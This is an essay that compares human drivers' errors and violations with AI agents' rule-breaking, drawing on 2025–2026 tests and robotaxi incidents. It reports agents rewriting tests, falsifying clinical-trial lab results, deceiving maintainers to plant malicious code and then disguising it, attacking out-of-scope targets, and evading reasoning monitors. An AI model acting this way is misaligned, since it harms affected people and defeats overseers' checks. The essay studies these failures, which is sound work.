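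Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally cheated more on the software projects. Among Anthropic's Claude models, however, the newer Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7. The set-up mattered at least as much as the choice of model. On puzzles with contradictory tests, the strictest instructions cut GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1%, and o3's from over 85% to 33%. On the software projects, letting GPT-5 hand the problem to a person reduced its cheating from 54% to 9%, but the same option had much less effect on Opus 4.1.

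Li and colleagues tested a wider range of misconduct, using 40 scenarios in which an agent can reach a performance target only by being dishonest. In one, an agent had to invite 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 qualified. One model altered the laboratory results of the 25 who did not. Each scenario had two versions, one in which the agent was ordered to meet the target and one in which it only had an incentive to. Four other AI models scored each run from 0 to 5, with 3 or more counting as an intentional violation. Violation rates for twelve current models ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20.

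They also ran older versions of nine of these models on the same scenarios.

| Model family | Older version | Newer version | Change in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok, 4.1 to 4.20 | 40.0% | 62.8% | +22.8 |
| GPT, 5.1 to 5.5 | 6.3% | 21.2% | +14.9 |
| Qwen, smaller models | 39.2% | 43.8% | +4.5 |
| Kimi K2 | 32.5% | 33.8% | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus, 4.5 to 4.7 | 1.3% | 0.0% | −1.3 |
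| GLM, 4.6 to 5.1 | 30.4% | 25.0% | −5.4 |
| MiniMax, M2 to M2.7 | 42.5% | 35.9% | −6.6 |
| Qwen, larger models | 35.4% | 28.8% | −6.7 |
| Gemini Pro, 3.0 to 3.1 | 55.6% | 43.8% | −11.8 |

Four rates rose and five fell, and the average change was an increase of just 1.3 points. Only the increases for Grok and GPT are too large to be plausibly due to chance. The results therefore don't support a general rise in violations, but they show that a more capable successor can be considerably worse.

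The average severity scores contain a hint of the pattern that people usually attribute to drivers. GLM's average fell from 1.96 to 0.92, a much clearer improvement than in its violation rate. Violations score from 3 to 5, so the old version's other runs must have averaged at least 0.6, and the new version's at most about 0.2. Scores below 3 cover negligence and breaches that the agent corrected itself, so these probably became rarer while intentional violations stayed about as common. This is only one model family, and no person checked the AI judges' scores.

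Lee and colleagues provided more recent evidence in November 2026, when they tested 12 publicly downloadable models on office tasks. They placed each rule either in the user's instructions or in a company document, and ran every task with and without "persistence", which meant telling the agent to finish the job and sending it back to work up to six times if it stopped early.

| Where the rule was | Violations without persistence | Violations with persistence |
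| --- | --- | --- |
| User's instructions | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| Company document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

In half of the tasks where an agent broke the rule only when told to persist, it did so before the first reminder, so the opening instruction to finish the job was enough. This matters for long unsupervised work. Lee and colleagues cite OpenAI's report on a security incident in July 2026, in which agents trained to be persistent turned increasingly to forbidden methods on tasks they couldn't solve.

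The models behind these averages fell into two groups. Without persistence, six models broke the rules in company documents on 50% to 66% of tasks, and the other six did so on 0.5% to 6.2%. All the models from OpenAI, Google and Meta were in the first group, and all those from the Chinese developers of Qwen, DeepSeek and GLM were in the second. A steady effect of capability would not produce such a gap. Differences in training are a more likely explanation, though these results can't show which part of the training is responsible. The results also don't cover the models that OpenAI and Google keep private.

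### Security tests in 2026

The most serious rule-breaking has come from tests of hacking skill, where testers give agents powerful tools and switch off some safety filters. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, ran one such test 122 times in July 2026, using seven models with internet access. The agents were supposed to break into a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the runs took unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project by deceiving its maintainers. A maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real harm.

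Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). The other five models took none in 44 runs. These percentages are less informative than they look because the runs were not independent: one agent left public messages and materials that later agents found and used.

The 19 actions may not all have been violations. OpenAI says the instructions identified the networks that agents could attack and named several systems as out of bounds, but AISI says it had not specifically told agents to avoid deceiving people or to limit their use of the internet. AISI is also unsure when the agents, in their reasoning, treated the targets as real and when they treated them as part of the exercise. But when someone publicly challenged the malicious code, the agent tried to make its earlier activity look harmless, which suggests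 it had recognized that people would object.

AISI also found that in some runs a faulty prompt had led agents to conclude that they could not finish the task within its limits. The faulty prompt can't explain every case, because agents sometimes behaved this way even when they had what they needed to solve the task as intended.

In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carries out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. According to The Next Web, Astra completed such an attack on out-of-scope targets in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's cyber filters were off during the tests. The newer, more skilful model broke the limits of its task more than four times as often.

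OpenAI's own tests suggest the opposite. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, an article by the software security company Socket, cites OpenAI's finding that Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. OpenAI also says that Astra is significantly less likely to make unauthorised transactions, lose data or get round controls in realistic workplace tests.

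Both sets of results may be accurate, because an agent can become more careful in the situations its developer has tested and trained for while behaving worse elsewhere. OpenAI revised the Astra document six days after publishing it to clarify how its tests relate to the model's training. In the revision, OpenAI warns that a lack of observed failures doesn't show that the model is reliable in other settings. It also cautions that models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, which could make their behaviour look better than it is.

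The fall in flags is also hard to interpret because a monitor that reads Astra's written reasoning may miss more if that reasoning reveals less. OpenAI found that Astra could evade its monitors in some tests, though mostly when the testers had told it to try. GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was at least easy to see. METR says it might become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, because they could have learned to avoid detection. Fewer detected violations are still some evidence of fewer violations, but the evidence is stronger when testers check what the agent did and not just what it wrote.

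### Whether failures become more systematic or more erratic

If capable agents increasingly broke rules in pursuit of a goal, we might expect their failures to become more consistent. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested this by giving models the same question or task many times, usually at least 30. They divided the failures into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

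Bias is the consistent part of a model's error, as when it picks the same wrong answer every time, and variance is the erratic part, as when it picks different answers on different attempts. "Error-incoherence" is variance's share of the total error. It ranges from 0, when all the error is consistent, to 1, when all of it is erratic.

The tests covered science and general-knowledge questions, coding tasks and questions about safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more erratic their failures became. This was partly because harder questions need more reasoning. But when Hägele and colleagues split the attempts at each question into shorter and longer ones, the longer ones were still more erratic, although about as many were correct.

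Within one family of models, larger versions made fewer errors overall. Their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions but tended to become more erratic on the hardest ones, though that last trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

This is good evidence against the idea that capability makes all failures more systematic. It is weaker evidence about violations, because a deliberate act can also be erratic, as when a driver speeds on purpose but only on some evenings. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in a proportion *p* of identical runs, and we score each violation as 1 and each compliant run as 0, with 0 always the ideal. The average squared error is then *p*, the squared bias is *p*², and the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), so the erratic share of the error is 1 − *p*. If *p*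 is GPT-5's 76% on ImpossibleBench, only 24% of the error would count as erratic. If *p* is Astra's 29.2% in the AISI simulations, 71% would, even if every one of those attacks was a clear violation.

An error can also be consistent, for example if an agent misreads the same ambiguous instruction every time, so the study doesn't measure the distinction between errors and violations. The most capable models it tested date from 2025, before the largest recent gains in agents' ability to work for hours. Hägele and colleagues conclude that research on reward hacking becomes more important, because flaws in what developers reward can remain even if agents don't consistently pursue one wrong goal.

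### More capable agents get more chances to break rules

An agent's exposure grows with its skill, much as a driver's grows with mileage. A weak agent that gets stuck on the first step never reaches the locked file or the missing signature, so it never has to choose whether to respect them. The number of violations is

violations per run = chances per run × share of chances taken.

Suppose an older agent reaches a forbidden shortcut in 20 of 100 runs and takes it in 10. A newer agent reaches it in 90 of 100 runs and takes it in 27. Violations have almost tripled, from 10% to 27% of runs, but the newer agent takes the shortcut in 30% of the runs where it reaches it, down from 50% for the older one. The newer agent does more damage even though it is less inclined to break the rule when it can.

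Something like this could account for much of the difference between Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol in AISI's simulations. Astra's 29.2% and Sol's 6.3% are rates of completed attacks, and completing an attack takes skill. On Irregular's easy security tasks, Astra succeeded 4.5 times as often as Sol. If both models had attempted forbidden attacks equally often and Astra had completed 4.5 times as many, its rate would have been about 28%, close to the observed figure. But on the medium tasks Astra succeeded only twice as often, which would give about 13%. Irregular's tasks are not the ones AISI used, so we can't tell from this calculation how much of the rise comes from skill, but it shows that the rise could have happened without any greater tendency to break rules.

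Skill can also reduce violations, since an agent that can solve a problem honestly has less to gain from cheating. If a newer model cheats less on ordinary tasks, the reason may only be that the tasks are easy for it. Both effects can operate in the same test, so the raw rates from METR's tasks and AISI's July runs are hard to compare between models. OpenAI's rate of flags per coding task has the same problem, because nobody has published how many of those tasks gave the agent a reason and an opportunity to misbehave.

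Tests that force a conflict between the goal and a rule come closest to measuring violations per opportunity, because every task contains at least one opportunity. But even these tests don't fully adjust for opportunity. ImpossibleBench counts only successful cheating, so an agent that tries to cheat and fails appears not to have cheated. In Lee and colleagues' tests, one of the weaker models, gpt-oss-20b, often used no work tools, so some of its apparent compliance was a failure to start the task.

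Persistence also increases exposure. It raised the typical number of tool uses per run from 22 to 41 (86%), while violations of rules in documents rose by 35%. Violations per tool use therefore fell, but this doesn't mean persistent agents follow rules better, because most tool uses offer no chance to break the rule and each run has only one protected item or group of items.

Lee and colleagues' data could support a better adjustment. They also ran each task without the rule, so that the same action was permitted, and recorded how often the agent took it. Suppose an agent takes the action in 60% of runs when it is allowed and in 30% when a rule forbids it. If the rule doesn't affect how far the agent gets, it broke the rule in about half of the runs in which it could have. Comparing this share across successive versions of a model would show whether the newer ones are more likely to break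 a rule when they can or only better at reaching the point where they can.

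## Whether the driver pattern should carry over to AI agents

Test results leave it open whether more capable agents break more rules. The research on drivers might give a reason to expect it, if this argument holds:

1. As drivers gain experience, they make fewer errors and commit more violations.
2. An AI agent that becomes more capable changes much as a driver does with experience.
3. The causes that lead drivers to break more rules also act on agents.
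4. Violations predict drivers' crashes better than errors do, and the same should be true of serious harm by agents.

Newer agents should then make fewer errors and break more rules, and their rule-breaking should be the better warning of serious harm.

The driver studies weaken the argument, because reported errors hardly fall in the first years of driving, and violations predict crashes little or no better than errors do when cameras record the crashes. The conclusion could still be true for other reasons. The Delegation Risk Framework's *Risk Decomposition* presents a similar view of AI systems in general. According to the paper, accidents should become rarer as systems become more capable, because they make fewer errors, while the risk of "defection" may grow because they also become better at deceiving people and pursuing the wrong goals.

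### Is capability like experience?

Drivers gain skill and a history of unpunished violations on the same trips, but an AI model can gain skill without that history. Much of a model's knowledge comes from text that people wrote, so it can learn how to delete a database without ever having deleted one.

CTO Advisor's *Two Escapes, One Problem* describes two failures by a coding agent, one involving cloud storage and the other a software test. The writer says the agent recalled more than any senior engineer he had managed but lacked the caution that engineers acquire through expensive mistakes, and he blames this gap for both failures. This is one practitioner's opinion, but it suggests an agent may be more like a driver who has memorised the manual than one who has driven for 15 years.

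A new model is also not the old one with more practice, because its developers may have changed the training data, the tasks and the penalties, any of which could cause a difference between versions. Comparing versions is like comparing a young driver from one driving school with an older driver from another. These changes may explain why violation rates in Li and colleagues' tests rose sharply from one GPT model to a later one but fell between two Gemini models.

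Developers can track a model much as researchers follow new drivers from the day they pass their test, by saving copies at intervals during a single training run and giving each copy the same tests. A model already in use is less like a driver gaining experience, because it usually learns nothing lasting from one job to the next. A year of unpunished shortcuts won't change a model's behaviour unless developers train it on the records.

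### Does training reward violations that nobody catches?

Outcome-based training, which reinforces whatever got a high score, is the closest counterpart to breaking traffic rules without being fined. Suppose an agent can solve a coding task honestly in 30% of attempts but can pass in 90% by rewriting the tests. If a pass scores 1, a failure scores 0, and nobody checks how the agent passed, cheating averages 0.9 and honest work 0.3, so the agent learns to cheat.

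Developers can prevent this by penalising violations directly. If they catch a share *d* of the cheating and give each caught attempt a score of −*P*, cheating averages

0.9 × (1 − *d*) − *P* × *d*.

Honest work scores better once *d* is high enough. The table shows how much of the cheating developers would have to catch.

| Honest success rate | Caught cheating scores 0 | Caught cheating scores −2 |
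| --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 67% | 21% |
| 80% | 11% | 3% |

The lower row counts against the analogy, because light checking is enough to deter an agent that can usually do the work honestly. But if developers move on to harder tasks as their models improve, the honest success rate drops again and so does the advantage of honesty.

Penalties discourage only the kinds of cheating that checks reliably detect. If developers catch nine in ten attempts to edit the tests but only one in twenty attempts to copy a leaked answer, training will discourage editing and reward copying. The young drivers whose insurance devices missed some of their speeding learned a similar lesson. If developers rely on a monitor that reads the agent's written reasoning, training may favour reasoning that doesn't mention the cheating.

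Training a model differs from a driver's experience in two ways. Training can reinforce only what a model tries, so a model that never attempts to cheat is never rewarded for cheating. Training also pools far more experience than any driver has. In the earlier invented example, most drivers finished the year ahead, although speeding did more harm than good on average. Someone with the records of 1,000 such drivers would find about 25 extra crashes in 500,000 trips and could see that the harm outweighed the benefit.

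The rarity of harm should therefore distort an agent's training less than it distorts a driver's learning, provided the harm lowers the agent's score. Practice environments have no real customers or patients to hurt, so developers have to add a penalty for harm themselves.

Tests of finished models can't show whether training caused their violations. A direct experiment would train three copies of one model on the same tasks:

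- one with a loophole that earns a high score;
- one with the loophole closed;
- one with the loophole open and a penalty for using it when caught.

Researchers would periodically test all three copies on new tasks with equal opportunities to break a rule. If the copy with the unpenalised loophole broke more and more rules on these tasks while the copy without a loophole did not, the reward for undetected violations would be the likely cause. If the penalised copy behaved well only when someone was checking, it would have learned to avoid detection.

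*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) cites a related finding by Baker and colleagues that OpenAI's models reasoned about reward hacking before they did it. This reasoning helps classify the hacking as a violation. To show that reward made the hacking more common, researchers also need to compare its frequency before and after training.

### Which of the drivers' causes are missing?

Agents lack much of what restrains drivers. A bad decision can't injure them, and they pay no fines. In Näätänen and Summala's theory, drivers slow down when their safety margin becomes uncomfortably small, but an agent has no such discomfort unless training or instructions provide a substitute. Reason thought people break fewer rules as they age because of things such as family ties and a sense of frailty, which agents also lack. So even if agents' violations rose at first, as new drivers' do, we'd have no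 reason to expect them to fall later.

Agents also lack many of the drivers' motives, such as wanting to get to work on time or impress friends in the car. Schneier on Security's *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* points out that machines don't get tired or frustrated as people do, which makes a counterpart to angry driving less likely.

But people can put pressure on agents. Lee and colleagues found more violations when they told agents to finish the job. This resembles the effect of hurry on a driver, although the agents had no reason of their own to rush.

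Spare capability may also matter for agents, though not in the way Fuller's theory describes. In that theory, drivers speed up when an easy drive leaves them with more spare capability than they like. An agent has no obvious reason to make an easy task harder, but its users may. Once it handles one-hour tasks reliably, they may give it day-long ones with wider permissions, which reduces its spare capability again. A more skilful agent can also find more ways round an obstacle. For example, it may find an administrator's password when a locked file would have stopped a weaker agent.

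An agent can also be overconfident without having any view of its own skill. If it underestimates the danger of a forbidden step, it has less reason to avoid it. Better judgement should reduce this kind of violation, so greater capability could make agents follow rules more closely in these cases.

### What human-error theory offers

Researchers who apply theories of human error to AI mostly use them to classify failures and find their causes. The driver analogy requires a stronger claim, that violations will rise, and most of these researchers don't make it.

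*A Hierarchical Error Framework for Reliable Automated Coding in Communication Research* (2025) draws on Reason's distinction between skill-based, rule-based and knowledge-based errors, but it sorts AI errors into its own layers of knowledge, reasoning and complexity. It does so because it doesn't assume that an AI system's thinking is structured like a person's. *TRAIL* (2025) divides agents' failures into reasoning errors, planning and coordination errors, and system execution errors. For example, it counts inventing a tool's output as a reasoning error. Neither scheme has a main category for breaking a rule on purpose.

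*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* breaks an agent's work into a repeating sequence of cognitive functions to find which one failed, for example when an agent overlooks a critical input. It uses "cognitive errors" to suggest hypotheses and find patterns across incidents, without claiming that agents have human-like minds. This use of the theory seems sound, because investigators can check whether an agent opened a file without deciding whether it "paid attention" as a driver does.

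Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) is closer to the popular summary of the driver research. It argues that more capable AI systems are likely to make fewer mistakes, because mistakes come from a lack of ability or information. It defines a mistake as an output that leads to harm the developer did not intend, from a system that did not know this would happen.

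That definition depends on knowing about the harm, whereas the DBQ's definition of a violation depends only on knowingly breaking a rule. An agent that breaks a rule on purpose, wrongly expecting no harm, has committed a violation by the DBQ's definition but made a mistake by DeepMind's. So if mistakes as DeepMind defines them became less common, we still would not know whether rule-breaking had fallen.

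Some behaviour fits neither category well. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) studied poker agents that restated a betting rule before acting. In one hand, an agent put its equity (roughly, its chance of winning) at 0.42, well above the rule's 0.217 threshold for raising, but chose not to raise because its hand had "marginal strength". In 99.5% of the 218 cases where agents misapplied a rule they had just stated, they played more cautiously than the rule required.

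These agents' departures from the rule were more likely mistakes in applying it than violations. The agents knew the rule, but they gained nothing obvious by departing from it, and in the example the agent reasoned as if its choice were a correct reading of the hand. Either way, a consistent bias towards caution is the opposite of what one would expect from the driver analogy.

Another objection is that AI agents shouldn't be compared to people. Surfing Complexity's *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (2026) compares agents that keep computer services running to automated control systems. Under Ashby's law, a principle from the study of control, a controller must be more complex to handle a wider range of situations. That complexity also makes its behaviour harder for people to reason about. This comparison draws attention to how the agent, its tools and its operators work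 together, much as Reason's account of the Zeebrugge ferry covered the crew's duties and the missing warning lights. The comparison to control systems gives no particular reason to expect more deliberate rule-breaking.

### From violations to serious harm

The correlations between drivers' scores and their crashes depend on lasting differences between people, and copies of one AI model have almost none. If 1,000 copies all have a 5% chance of breaking a rule in each run, their tendency to break rules can't predict which copies will cause harm, even if every serious incident follows a violation.

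Different models do vary, but there are few of them. With the 12 current models that Li and colleagues tested, a correlation between violations and harm would have to exceed about .58 to be distinguishable from chance. The models would also differ in who uses them and what those users let them do.

A correlation also does not show what share of the harm comes from violations. That share depends on how many errors and violations there are and how often each leads to harm. The figures below are invented and assume that each incident has only one cause.

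| | Older agent | Newer agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Errors | 1,000 | 200 |
| Violations | 20 | 60 |
| Expected incidents from errors, at 0.1% each | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Expected incidents from violations, at 2% each | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Total expected incidents | 1.4 | 1.4 |

Violations cause 29% of the older agent's incidents and 86% of the newer one's, but the newer agent is no more dangerous overall. The chance of harm from each violation could also rise if newer agents get wider access, or fall if they become better at judging when a shortcut is safe.

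DeepMind's paper describes severe harm as much less likely to come from mistakes than from misuse or misalignment (roughly, an AI system knowingly acting against its developer's intent), so its plans leave mistakes out. It makes a partial exception for military uses, where competition could lead countries to deploy unreliable systems. The paper's judgement about mistakes is a forecast, not a measured rate, and it doesn't compare errors with violations as the DBQ defines them.

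A better test would resemble the earlier proposal to fit speed limiters to a random half of habitual speeders' cars. Researchers could give agents the same simulated tasks and permissions, block forbidden actions in a random half of the runs, and compare how much serious harm followed. In another set of runs, they could correct the agents' errors before the errors took effect. Repeating both comparisons with successive models would show whether violations were causing a growing share of the harm.

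### Automated cars

Automated cars are the closest real case, because they share the roads with human drivers and researchers can count their crashes in the same way. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over 270 million miles to June 2026. It estimates the difference at 841 crashes, which implies that its cars had about 185, or 0.7 per million miles compared with 3.8 for human drivers. It also reports 95% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries.

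Waymo calculated these figures itself. Its human benchmarks are for surface streets, so the figures don't show how its cars compare with human drivers on freeways. Insurance data also point to fewer crashes. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers in general. The reductions were 86% and 90% when Waymo was compared with newer cars that have driver-assistance features.

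Exposure matters here too. The Los Angeles Times article *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that crashes involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company added vehicles, while its crash rate per million miles has been falling.

Waymo has made its cars more forceful. In NPR's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025), Katherine Bindley recalls that the early cars always gave way when they reached a four-way stop at the same time as another car. The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) quotes a Waymo manager who says the company needed "confidently assertive" cars to expand in San Francisco's busy traffic. People have since seen the cars change lanes without signalling, and police in San Bruno stopped one for an illegal U-turn. Waymo told Bindley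 that it doesn't intend the cars to bend any rules of the road.

Falling crash rates and more assertive driving look rather like the pattern in new drivers. But sightings of assertive driving don't give a rate of violations per mile, so we can't tell whether violations have risen. They do suggest that the company, rather than the car, may be rewarded for pushy driving. If timid cars hold up traffic and limit the business, managers have a reason to change the software.

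The crash totals also do not show whether violations or errors cause the remaining crashes. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites an analysis of 56.7 million Waymo miles in which, of eleven crash types, collisions between vehicles at intersections fell the most. Human drivers cause such collisions by running red lights and by failing to look, so Waymo's advantage could come from fewer violations, fewer errors or both.

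### Error, violation or designer's choice?

Tesla's "rolling stop" was clearly a designer's choice. The software let cars pass through all-way stops at up to 5.6 mph without stopping, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) from NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator. Seven conditions had to hold, including that the owner had enabled the feature, the car detected no relevant traffic, pedestrians or cyclists nearby, and every road at the junction had a limit of 30 mph or less. Tesla knew of no resulting crashes when it recalled 53,822 cars to disable the feature.

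A car that rolled through a stop sign under those conditions was working as designed, so the software had made no error. The designers, and to some extent the owner, had chosen to break the rule. The conditions Tesla wrote down resemble what an experienced driver may learn from practice about where a violation is least dangerous.

Responsibility is more divided in Tesla's "Mad Max" mode. According to release notes quoted in EVXL's *NHTSA Investigates Tesla's 'Mad Max' FSD Mode After Drivers Report Routine Speeding* (2025), more assertive driving profiles have a higher top speed. Electrek reported that within a day of the mode's release, people had seen cars using it roll through stop signs and exceed speed limits by more than 15 mph. Tesla designed the profile and the driver selects it, but NHTSA, as quoted in Carrier Management (2025), holds the driver fully responsible for obeying traffic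 law.

Other breaches are harder to classify. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) describes an inquiry into 58 incidents, with 14 crashes and 23 injuries, in which Teslas ran red lights, entered opposing lanes or broke other traffic laws. Some drivers complained that the car had failed to detect or display the correct signal, which would be an error. Other cars stopped completely at a red light and then drove on. A witness couldn't tell whether they had misread the light or given it too little weight.

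Even Waymo's explanation of its freeway incidents leaves open whether they were errors or violations. On one day in May 2026, seven of its cars drove between cones into lanes with active construction. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes this to the software "inappropriately prioritizing" the avoidance of other hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the construction zone. Failing to recognise the zone is an error. If the software recognised it and drove in anyway, the act looks more like a violation, but the cause may be a mistake engineers made in ranking the dangers.

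Engineers could separate these explanations by replaying the recorded scene with the cones and signs correctly labelled. If the car then stays out, its perception failed the first time. If it still drives in, its priorities are at fault, and the design records should show whether anyone chose them knowing the result.

Waymo changed both its cars' recognition and their priorities, but three of them later entered another closed construction zone. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that California then barred the company's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November 2026.

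Most of the school bus incidents that NHTSA is reviewing happened after Waymo said it had updated every affected car, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo says it has received no citations for such incidents since March 2026. ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?* reports that, in the case that prompted the first inquiry, Waymo said its car had approached from an angle where the flashing lights and stop sign weren't visible. That would make the breach an error, at least at first.

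In one case in Austin, a person made the clearest error. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by federal crash investigators, describes a Waymo car that was the first vehicle to stop for a bus picking up children. The car prompted a remote assistant to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and the account doesn't establish whether their drivers missed the signals or ignored them.
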